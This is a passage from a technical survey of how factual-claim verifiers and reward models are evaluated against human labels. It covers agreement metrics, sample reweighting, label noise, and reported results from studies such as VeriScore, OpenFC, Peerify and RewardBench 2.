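Human labels are expensive, and in a random sample most of them would go to claims that the verifier accepts. A researcher who wants to study both kinds of verdict might therefore ask people to label 500 accepted claims and 500 rejected ones. Agreement in that sample isn't agreement on all claims:

| | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that are true | 94.4% | 86.6% |
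| Rejected claims that are false | 57.1% | 76.9% |
| Agreement in the balanced sample | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Agreement on all claims | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| J calculated from the balanced sample | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| J on all claims | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Verifier 1 rejects 28% of claims, but rejections make up half the sample, so the sample overrepresents the verdicts it most often gets wrong. Even J misleads here, ranking the worse verifier higher. Balancing a sample by *human label* doesn't affect J, because researchers then draw true and false claims separately, which leaves the share of each that the verifier accepts unchanged. Balancing by *verdict* preserves the precision of acceptances and rejections but distorts both recalls.

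The remedy is to weight each labelled claim by

weight = share of all claims with that verdict / share of the sample with that verdict

For Verifier 1, accepted claims get a weight of 0.72/0.5 = 1.44 and rejected ones 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. The sample should contain about 472 true and 28 false claims among those accepted, and 214 true and 286 false among those rejected. Multiplying by the weights gives the original counts of 680, 40, 120 and 160, and the researcher can calculate every measure from these. The only extra information needed is the verifier's overall acceptance rate, which can be measured without human labour.

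Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In Verifier 2's sample, each accepted claim weighs nearly nine times as much as each rejected one, so a few labelling mistakes among the accepted claims can noticeably change the result. Reweighting also can't make up for claims that had no chance of selection, so it can't reveal shared errors from a sample of disagreements alone.

### When the labels are wrong

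All the figures so far assume correct labels. Suppose instead that annotators mislabel 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with the verifier's. A perfect verifier would then agree with them on 90% of claims. Its J would fall much further. Of the 1,000 claims, annotators would call 260 false, and 80 of those would actually be true. The measured J becomes

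measured J = actual J × (share of claims labelled true that are true − share of claims labelled false that are true)

The bracket is 720/740 − 80/260, or 0.67. No verifier can score higher than that unless it shares the annotators' mistakes, and Verifier 1 would drop from 0.65 to 0.43. The maximum would be 0.80 with equal numbers of true and false claims, and 0.32 with 95% true claims. So J depends on the mix of claims once the labels are noisy, which weakens one of the main reasons for preferring it. Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the truth is known, but for many factual claims the truth isn't known and researchers have only an annotator's label.

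Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how noisy their labels are. If two annotators were each wrong on 10% of claims, independently of each other, they would agree on only 82%, while a perfect verifier would agree with either of them on 90%. A verifier can therefore exceed human–human agreement simply because both annotators' mistakes lower that figure. Min and colleagues found 88% agreement between annotators on PerplexityAI's claims. If the two annotators' errors were independent, each was wrong about 6% of the time and a perfect verifier would have scored about 94%. If both tended to overlook the same factual errors, they were wrong more often than that, and the verifier's score would be less informative than the high agreement suggests.

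Reporting both percent agreement and kappa is good practice. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Peerify*, a study of claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Two annotators independently gave each of 300 claims one of four labels, from "supported" to "not determined", and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.96. The automated labels matched the annotators' consensus on 90.3% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.87. Two language models produced the automated labels and a person settled their disagreements, so a verifier working alone would probably agree less with the annotators.

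The same dataset shows that consistent annotators don't guarantee a fair test. Its 800 claims have two sets of labels, one based on how the papers' authors responded to the reviewer and one based on the manuscript alone. OpenAI's o4-mini, judging from manuscript passages found by keyword search, matched 23% of the first set and 49% of the second. It matched 24% of the hand-labelled claims, which come from the first set. An author may concede a point that the manuscript never mentions, and a verifier that sees only the manuscript has no access to that concession.

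### When more than one label is defensible

Some claims have no single correct label. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim. That is reasonable for a birth year, but annotators could disagree about whether a source supports "the film was a commercial success". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of *forced choice*, where annotators must choose one option even though they consider several reasonable.

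Suppose the annotators and a language model all consider both "supported" and "unsupported" reasonable for 100 such claims. When each must choose one label, the annotators mark 70 claims as unsupported, perhaps because they prefer to be strict, and the model marks 80 as supported. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on about 38 claims, even though they read the evidence the same way. Another model that was as strict as the annotators would agree with them more often on these claims, even if it understood the clear ones less well.

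As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, called a *response set*. An item counts as positive if the share of ratings that include a given option reaches a cutoff, such as one half. The first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, defines two measures of how useful a judge is. *Decision consistency* is the share of items that the judge and the raters place on the same side of the cutoff. *Estimation bias* is the share of items that the judge counts as positive minus the share that the raters do.

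In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The loss may be smaller for narrow factual claims, because the experiment in the first version concerned toxicity, and people probably disagree more about toxicity than about whether an encyclopaedia supports a date. It should be larger for the vague or evaluative claims that splitters often extract from long answers.

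### Claims, answers and systems

A verifier's outputs can match human judgements of individual claims, of whole answers, or of which of several models is the most factual. High agreement at one level doesn't imply high agreement at the others.

A verifier's average score over many claims can be accurate even if many of its verdicts are wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel. Min and colleagues validated FActScore by comparing its estimate of a system's overall score with the human score. People had scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI at 71.5%, and the paper reported an error below two points for the automatic estimate. They then used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 other models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

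A hypothetical verifier checks 1,000 of ChatGPT's claims, 583 of which are supported. It wrongly rejects 100 supported claims and wrongly accepts 100 unsupported ones. Its estimate that 58.3% of the claims are supported is exactly right, even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. With the same error rates on supported and unsupported claims, it would estimate 49.0% for InstructGPT, which is 6.5 points too high, and 66.1% for PerplexityAI, which is 5.4 points too low, because the two kinds of error cancel out at only one level of factuality. This could explain why Min and colleagues had to use different variants of their checker to get close to the human score for each model.

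The errors can also fail to cancel out within a single system. ChatGPT's score from human labels fell from about 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure, a drop of 64 points. The hypothetical verifier's scores would be 71% and 33%, a drop of 38 points, even though its overall score matches the human one.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) looked for such problems in five verifiers, using 11 datasets of claims that people had compared with documents (14 after splitting one dataset by source). GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 76.9% and 76.7%, but they often rejected different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported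 ones. For MiniCheck, these two percentages were almost exactly reversed, so the balanced accuracies were similar, at 60.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 60.0% for MiniCheck.

GPT-4 Turbo's results on summaries from two sources show cancellation working and failing. The figures are per 100 claims, using the average error rate of the six systems that wrote the summaries:

| | Council meetings (MeetingBank) | Broadcast interviews (MediaSum) |
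|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims according to people | 18 | 19–20 |
| Unsupported claims that GPT-4 Turbo accepted | about 5 | about 12 |
| Supported claims that it rejected | about 6 | about 3 |
| Error in the estimated number of unsupported claims | about +1 | about −9 |

The verifier was similarly accurate on both sources, making roughly 12 mistakes per 100 claims on the first and 15 on the second. Its estimate of how often the systems erred was nearly right on one source but about half the true figure on the other. On the interviews, a smaller MiniCheck model based on RoBERTa was within half a point of GPT-4 Turbo in balanced accuracy but overestimated every system's error rate by 11 to 15 points.

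Mistakes compound when the unit is a whole answer. Godbole and Jia count an answer as supported only if every claim in it is. For one system's interview summaries, people found errors in 49% of the summaries, GPT-4 Turbo in 19% and the RoBERTa model in 79%. Verifiers 1 and 2 show how quickly this happens. If their mistakes on different claims are independent, they accept whole answers at these rates:

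| Answer | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all true | 44% | 86% |
| 5 claims, one false | 10% | 53% |
| J on five-claim answers | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10 claims, all true | 20% | 74% |
| 10 claims, one false | 5% | 46% |
| J on ten-claim answers | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Verifier 1 is much better than the other verifier at judging single claims, but it is no better on five-claim answers and clearly worse on ten-claim answers. It rejects 15% of true claims, so the longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain a true claim that the verifier rejects. A developer who wants to filter whole answers should therefore measure agreement on whole answers that are as long as the ones the policy writes.

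To measure agreement on rankings, Godbole and Jia checked whether a verifier found a statistically significant difference between two systems when human labels did, and none when they did not. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and MiniCheck 7B on 20%. The verifiers missed some significant differences and found others that the human labels did not show, but never reversed one. On the interview summaries, the human labels put the rate of unsupported claims between 18.6% and 20.4% for all six systems, too close to tell them apart. GPT-4 Turbo put it at 6.3% for one system and 11.2% to 12.7% for the rest, which wrongly made that one system look better than the others.

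Another common measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of systems in the correct order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, so one wrong pair gives 13/15, or 0.87. GPT-4 Turbo's average tau over six datasets was 0.84, higher than MiniCheck 7B's 0.67. Tau gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, whether the two systems are nearly tied or far apart, so it is noisy with six similar systems.

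Error rates differ between systems partly because verifiers rely on shared wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appeared in the document. Verifiers tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily, and they accepted unsupported claims that copied most of their wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the document. So a system that paraphrases will look worse than it is when compared with one that copies. Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate, but mislabelled benchmark items could account for some of these failures.

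### Correcting an observed support rate

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the share of claims that a verifier accepts. Solving the earlier equation for x gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / J

Verifier 1 accepts 72% of the 1,000 claims, and (0.72 − 0.20) / 0.65 = 0.80. Verifier 2 accepts 89.6%, and (0.896 − 0.60) / 0.37 = 0.80. Both calculations give the correct share of 80%.

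Dividing by J also multiplies any error in the observed rate. The factor is 1.5 for Verifier 1 and 4.6 for GPT-4 Turbo on ExpertQA, where J was about 0.22. The formula can also return impossible values. For example, if Verifier 2 accepted 55% of a model's claims, the corrected rate would be negative.

The correction also assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones, which is a more serious difficulty. Suppose only 70% of another model's claims are true, but its false claims are more plausible and Verifier 1 accepts 40% of them. Verifier 1 will then accept 71.5% of all the claims, almost the same as before, and the corrected estimate of the share that are true will be 79%. The same problem can arise between stages of training, because a policy's claims keep changing as it trains.

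Godbole and Jia tested the correction with MiniCheck 7B on answers from six systems. They measured the verifier's error rates on one system, corrected the estimates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also tried moving the verifier's threshold, either to make its estimate for the first system exactly right or to maximise balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points:

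| Task | No correction | Formula | Threshold set for zero bias | Threshold set for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses on Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula improved the estimates on one task and worsened them on three. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, as Collot and colleagues advise, worsened them on all four. This is compatible with their advice, because a high J preserves the *difference* between two models' scores but doesn't make either score correct. Setting the threshold for zero bias makes false positives and false negatives cancel on the first system. It helped here because they also roughly cancelled on the others, but they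 might not on a system with a very different error rate.

The formula was least accurate when Godbole and Jia measured the error rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That system made the fewest unsupported claims, too few to estimate the FPR reliably, and the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6.

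## How accurate are current claim verifiers?

Claim verifiers agree with human judgements fairly often when they are given the relevant text. They do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves, and on some specialist material they do little better than giving every claim the same verdict.

### Claims with a document supplied

MiniCheck, the small verifier in several of the comparisons above, dates from 2024. Its developers trained it on synthetic examples, including ones that required combining facts from several sentences. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of existing datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim, and found that it came close to GPT-4 at a small fraction of the cost. Godbole and Jia's tests fit that result, with MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo scoring nearly the same, at about 77% balanced accuracy. The best macro F1 on the cleaned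 14-benchmark set is 86, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because that set excludes ambiguous claims and the measure is different.

In 2026, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested verifiers on the easiest version of the task. They gave each verifier 500 claims taken directly from machine-learning papers, along with the paragraph each claim came from. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 98.8% of the claims and GPT-5-mini 95.8%, while three other models accepted 82% to 87%. Every claim was supported, so the test can reveal false negatives but not false positives, and a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

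Older *entailment* models, which classify whether one short text implies another, failed on the same claims. When given retrieved passages instead of the exact paragraph, one based on RoBERTa accepted about 7% of the claims, and the best of the three accepted 51%. These models read only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so they often didn't reach the relevant passage.

Verifiers don't share one direction of error when people supply the document, as GPT-4 Turbo's leniency and MiniCheck's strictness on ExpertQA showed.

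### Claims checked against search results

For VeriScore, Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from model answers, each with up to ten Google results. The annotators first marked every result as supporting, contradicting or inconclusive, and then labelled the claim as a whole. All three labelled the same 50 claims. They were unanimous on 82% of these, and two of the three agreed on another 14%, so any two annotators agreed on about 87% of the claims on average. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.73. Only one annotator labelled each of the other 270 claims.

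The researchers then gave four language models the same claims and search results. One version of the prompt offered two verdicts, supported and unsupported. The other offered three, and the researchers merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" afterwards. They published only F1 scores, but with 176 supported and 144 unsupported claims, those scores determine the underlying counts:

| Model | Verdicts offered | Supported claims accepted (of 176) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 144) | Youden's J |
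|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Two | 170 | 72 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Three | 169 | 57 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Two | 161 | 47 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Three | 171 | 67 | 0.51 |

The other two models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, accepted between 62 and 74 of the unsupported claims. All four models therefore erred mainly by accepting unsupported claims, which the headline figure doesn't show. Song and colleagues chose GPT-4o with three verdicts because they considered it the most balanced across supported and unsupported claims. It had the highest F1 on supported claims, 0.841, but a program that accepts everything would score 0.71 on that measure. Claude 3 Opus with two verdicts had almost the same F1 on supported claims (0.839), did better on unsupported claims and had the higher J. Both agreed with the human labels on about 80% of claims, somewhat less than the annotators agreed with each other.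 The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Adding a third verdict made GPT-4o stricter and Claude more lenient.

These models date from the first half of 2024. Because they were expensive to run, Song and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 13,403 verdicts from GPT-4o. How well the small model agrees with people is unclear, because the paper's text gives its F1 as 0.841, while the results table lists that score for GPT-4o. About 75% of GPT-4o's training verdicts were "supported", compared with 55% of the human labels. The two sets contain different claims, but the difference is what one would expect if GPT-4o were more lenient than the human annotators.

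VeriFastScore, a faster successor from 2025, uses one fine-tuned model to extract and check all of an answer's claims at once. Its evaluation relied largely on how closely its scores matched VeriScore's. This measures how well it imitates VeriScore, and a model that imitates VeriScore well will also accept many of the unsupported claims that VeriScore accepts.

### Verifiers trained to search

VeriScore searches once, using the exact words of the claim. Newer verifiers write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. Developers train these verifiers through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human labels.

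In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 3 billion parameters in this way. The models could search a fixed collection of texts up to three times, and then had to choose between "support", "refute" and "not enough info" and list the passages they relied on. The table shows results, in percentages, for Qwen2.5 3B before and after training, with GPT-4o for comparison. Each dataset has equal numbers of claims with each label, so guessing would get a third of the labels right, or half on HOVER, which has only two labels.

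| Dataset | Label right: before / after / GPT-4o | Label and passages exactly right: before / after / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 50 / 61 / 65 | 17 / 29 / 27 |
| EX-FEVER | 43 / 61 / 55 | 18 / 32 / 25 |
| FEVER | 63 / 70 / 74 | 19 / 49 / 41 |
| SciFact | 54 / 63 / 75 | 23 / 39 / 38 |
| HOVER | 62 / 64 / 74 | 46 / 54 / 59 |

The largest gain, 30 points on FEVER in the last column, comes mostly from citing fewer irrelevant passages. Before training, the model often found the necessary passages but listed irrelevant ones as well. Under a score that allows extra passages alongside the necessary ones, it improved only from 47% to 56%.

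The results for GPT-4o show how much accuracy depends on the search. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the evidence for each claim and kept only the claims, about 70%, for which it chose the right label and exactly the right passages. When GPT-4o had to search for the evidence itself, it chose the right label for only 55% to 75% of these claims. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, but failed searches probably account for most of them. The filter also removed many ambiguous and mislabelled claims, so all the figures in the table are likely to be higher than they would be on the full datasets.

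The trained model missed evidence more often than it judged insufficient evidence to be enough. On SciFact, it recognised 90% of the claims that lacked enough evidence, but chose the right label for no more than half of the others. Refuted claims were generally the hardest. On FEVEROUS, the model got both the label and the passages exactly right for 30% of supported claims and 11% of refuted ones. He et al. suggest that refuted claims are harder because refuting a claim requires specific counter-evidence, which a page on the right subject may not contain.

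Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, moved the task to the open web. Their verifier, based on Qwen3 8B, can make up to 30 searches and page visits per claim and uses nine on average. They first trained it on 4,361 worked examples, in which GPT-5.1 had corrected another model's reasoning and searches step by step. They then used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that it did not yet solve reliably. The verifier could not open fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim, since these might have given away the answer. The test labels come mostly from professional fact-checkers and subject experts. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

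| Benchmark | Training claims from the same dataset | GPT-5.4, no search | GPT-5.4, own search | OpenFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checkers) | Yes | 53.4 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| SciFact (science) | Yes | 79.3 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | Yes | 44.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 |
| ClaimPlus (recent, general) | No | 51.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | No | 48.6 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
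| HealthFC (health) | No | 61.5 | 55.9 | 57.3 |

OpenFC has the highest average, at 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with search. Nearly all of that lead comes from the datasets that also supplied OpenFC's training claims, where it is ahead by about 10 points. On the other three datasets, it leads by 0.6 points. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because it used OpenAI's own search tool, which was exempt from the ban on fact-checking sites.

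Part of what OpenFC learned is probably each dataset's labelling convention. It recognised 68% of the claims that QuanTemp++ labels as having conflicting evidence, while GPT-5.4 recognised 9%. On ClaimPlus, which OpenFC had not trained on, the figures were 18% for OpenFC and 15% for GPT-5.4. If OpenFC had become much better at noticing conflicts in general, more of its advantage should have carried over to ClaimPlus.

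Both verifiers give definite verdicts too often. HealthFC labels 423 of its 750 claims as lacking enough evidence, so a program that always gave this answer would score 56.4%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with search and OpenFC. OpenFC correctly labelled 40% of these claims. On Climate-FEVER, both verifiers correctly labelled only about 6% of such claims. Some of the verdicts marked wrong there may be correct, since Climate-FEVER's labels rest on five Wikipedia passages per claim and a web search could find more evidence. Wang and colleagues left out SciFact's claims of this kind for a similar reason, but kept them in the other two datasets. Keeping them may be why GPT-5.4 scored lower on both with search than without it.

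The training reward can make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues used standard GRPO, accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 66.2% to 71.6%, but macro F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.8, as one would expect if the model neglected the rarer labels. Their full method avoids this by giving claims with those labels more weight during training updates and adding a small bonus for efficient searching.

Memory may inflate scores on older benchmarks. GPT-5.4 got 79% right on SciFact, a benchmark from 2020, without searching. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) report in *VERITAS* that accuracy drops on claims published after a model's training data ends, so they add new claims from professional fact-checkers to their benchmark every quarter. They also found that only about 0.3% of fact-checkers' reviews concerned claims that held up, so a verifier tuned on such reviews has seen a much smaller share of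 these claims than a language model's answers contain.

### Claims from peer reviews

The lowest scores come from Peerify, whose claims are peer reviewers' statements about machine-learning papers. The automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of the 300 hand-labelled claims. The best verifier, Qwen3 8B given the whole manuscript, matched 37.7%. Always answering "partially supported" would have matched 35.7%, more than GPT-5-mini's 31.7%.

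Both figures can be right because the models that produced the automated labels, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the authors' replies to the reviewers, which the verifiers never saw.

GPT-5-mini's results show how large this effect is, because it judged the same 800 claims in both settings. Its verdict matched the final label about 80% of the time when it had the authors' reply and 28% when it had the manuscript. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because the final label was GPT-5-mini's own verdict whenever Claude agreed with it.

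The human referee mattered too. The two models agreed on only 60% of the 800 claims, and in 8% of the other cases the referee chose a label that neither had given. So the 90.3% describes two models and a human referee, all with access to the authors' reply. (One caption in the paper says that the audited labels came from the manuscript instead. The counts don't fit, because the manuscript-based labels mark 45% of claims as "not determined" and the audited ones only 13%.)

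Giving the verifier and the labellers the same evidence removes only part of the gap. The two models and a referee based the second set of labels on the manuscript. Against those labels, o4-mini scored 44% with the full text and 51% with retrieved passages, while always answering "not determined" would score 45%. It scored 54% with the full text on the 175 claims for which both sets of labels agree. These claims are therefore hard to verify even when the evidence matches, though Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested compact models and larger ones might do better.

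The verifiers also apply different thresholds between labels. Qwen3 8B labelled 60.5% of the 800 claims "partially supported", but 38.8% were partially supported according to the labels based on the authors' replies. "Partially supported" is also the most common label among the hand-labelled claims, so using it often probably helped Qwen3 8B rank first on those claims.

### Where the errors come from

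Some claims lose the context needed to check them. One of VeriScore's claims was that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. Several people have that name, and the three annotators gave three different verdicts. Models that split text into claims still produce many like this. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had o4-mini audit the output of three open models, the best scored only 0.52 out of 1 for producing claims that could stand alone.

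Search often fails to return the evidence a verifier needs. In VeriScore's study, annotators found the first result informative for 35.6% of claims and the tenth for 13.3%. Snippets also cut off useful text. For example, they left out a notice at the bottom of one page stating that Google maintains the software framework Angular.

Even when a search finds relevant evidence, the verifier may not connect it with the claim. VeriScore rejected a claim that railways can place extra locomotives along a long train to spread the pulling force, because the search result used the term "DPUs" instead of "locomotives". Other claims require more steps of reasoning. A verifier checking whether Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era would have to combine facts about trade, taxidermy and dates, because no single snippet contains them all.

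Numbers and other exact details can make a verifier too strict. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues inspected 150 errors on claims taken directly from papers, this time with retrieved passages:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The verifier had the right passage but wanted an exact detail restated | 55.3% |
| The search missed the supporting passage | 36.0% |
| The verdict was malformed | 8.7% |

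In one case, GPT-5-mini did not confirm an accuracy score of 44.91% that the paper reported. Every claim in this set was supported, so the breakdown covers only false negatives. o4-mini may also have accepted some claims without evidence. It accepted 90% of the claims, although the best search method placed the claim's source section among its ten passages only 53% of the time. The other possible explanation is that different passages repeated the information.

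Finally, a search cannot find support for some claims, whether or not they are true. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that the annotators had marked inconclusive and tried to settle them by reading the full pages and searching further. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained open. The sample is small, but it suggests that better retrieval would resolve few of these claims. Many sounded reasonable, such as the claim that detailed interviews with patients and their contacts help to establish timelines. A verifier that requires support will reject that claim, although few readers would call it an error.

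### What splitting does to measured accuracy

Accuracy scores for single claims all depend on how the text was split into claims. In the Peerify comparison, three splitters extracted 739, 923 and 2,464 claims from the same peer reviews. If the extra claims are easy, the verifier's accuracy rises even though the verifier hasn't improved. Suppose it judges 75 of 100 substantial claims correctly. If a second splitter adds 50 trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number" (which SAFE once extracted), and the verifier judges them all correctly, its accuracy rises from 75% to 83% (125/150).

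Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by extracting only claims worth checking. Annotators preferred the resulting lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. This shows the claims were more sensible, but not how much the better splitting changed the accuracy of the verdicts.

Finer splitting can also remove the hardest part of a claim. One model answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship *solidified* his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. If a splitter turned this into two claims, that he won and that he had such a reputation, a verifier might judge both correctly without checking whether the victory solidified his reputation. This kind of claim is common outside biographies. Claims from explanatory answers averaged 12 words in Song and colleagues' sample, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographies.

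A verifier can agree with human annotators even when an answer has been split into claims badly. If the splitter drops a name or a condition from a true sentence, the annotator and the verifier may both reject what is left. The verifier's verdict then counts as correct, but the answer loses credit for a true statement. To catch this, annotators have to judge the original sentence as well as the claims extracted from it.

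## How well do reward models judge factuality, and what do their benchmark scores predict?

Only the differences between a preference reward model's scores are meaningful, so researchers test these models by ranking. The model scores one good answer and one or more worse answers to the same question, and it succeeds if the good answer scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines *ranking accuracy* as the share of successes and describes it as the main measure for reward models, largely because it requires only preference labels, not true scores for the answers.

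A reward model can rank answers perfectly without identifying any of the false statements in them. Suppose it gives 8.4 to a biography with one wrong date and 7.9 to one with four. The order is right, but a reader can't tell from either score that the biography contains errors, and a developer who accepted everything above 7 would accept both. A claim verifier that accepted the same wrong dates would have five false positives.

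Many older benchmarks use pairs of answers, so guessing gets 50% right. With one good answer among four, guessing gets 25%, so scores on the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. If a reward model picks the good answer out of four 75% of the time, the good answer loses to one, two or all three of the bad answers in the other 25% of cases. If the good answer were paired with each bad one instead, the model's accuracy would be between 75% and 92%.

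### The factuality questions in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this four-answer kind with six parts, one of which covers factuality. Its 475 factuality prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier benchmarks had not used. Nine language models answered them, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. One wrong answer about the differences between Test and one-day cricket contains the false claim that each team plays at least four innings in a Test match (the maximum is two).

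The labels come from language models rather than people. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and the researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers dropped the question if it disagreed with GPT-4o, as it did in about 30% of cases, and they checked only some of the remaining examples themselves. A high score therefore means that a reward model agrees with the two language models on questions where they agree with each other, and any mistakes that both make are still in the benchmark.

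These are the scores of some of the strongest judges in the published results, in per cent. Some are reward models that output a score, and others are language models that the researchers prompted to rate or compare the answers:

| Judge | Type | Factuality | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | Language model | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 84.1 |
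| Claude Opus 4 | Language model | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, based on Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 67.4 | 77.7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which it picked the labelled answer. This is probably because the instructions differed. The researchers told it to find the most *accurate* answer when they were building the benchmark, but when they tested models, they told them to find the best answer or rate each answer from 1 to 10. Some of the gap may also be ordinary variation between runs. If the wording explains most of the gap, a model that can spot the errors may still give them little weight when asked about quality in general,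 which is how people usually judge answers when they produce preference data.

The scores may also overstate how well reward models judge factuality. More than half of the questions use wrong answers that a model was told to write. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more difficulty with the errors that models make unprompted, which are the kind a policy makes during training.

Training data made a large difference to factuality scores. The researchers trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on a preference dataset, the Tulu mix, and the other on the Skywork dataset. The Tulu model averaged 69.4% overall and the Skywork model 70.5%, but on factuality the Tulu model scored 75.4% and the Skywork model 62.5%. A developer choosing by the overall average would have picked the model that is much worse on facts. Part of the Tulu model's advantage may come from its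 labels, since GPT-4o judged the 270,000 preference pairs in the Tulu mix and also labelled the factuality questions.

### Selecting answers and training on the scores

Malik and colleagues first tested what the benchmark predicts by using 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that had not yet had any preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated strongly with the average result of its picks (Pearson's r = 0.87). Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality had the highest correlation.

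The experiment is too narrow to show that the factuality score best predicts how useful a reward model will be. Five of the seven tests cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and following precise instructions, and a sixth covers general chat. Only PopQA asks for facts about the world, and it was one of the two tests that correlated least with the benchmark. The researchers suggest that detecting false statements helps in many subjects. Strong reward models may also be better at everything, in which case a good factuality score would mostly reflect general ability.

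The researchers also tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 answers were right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from a fairly weak policy that made many mistakes.

The training experiment used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models and measured its average score over nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained by DPO on the Tulu mix averaged 60.3.

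| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

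The benchmark was good at exposing very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. One scored 6.1%, well below chance, and made the policy much worse. Above about 50%, the score no longer helped predict which reward model would produce a better policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the one that scored 55.6% produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance across those nine is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

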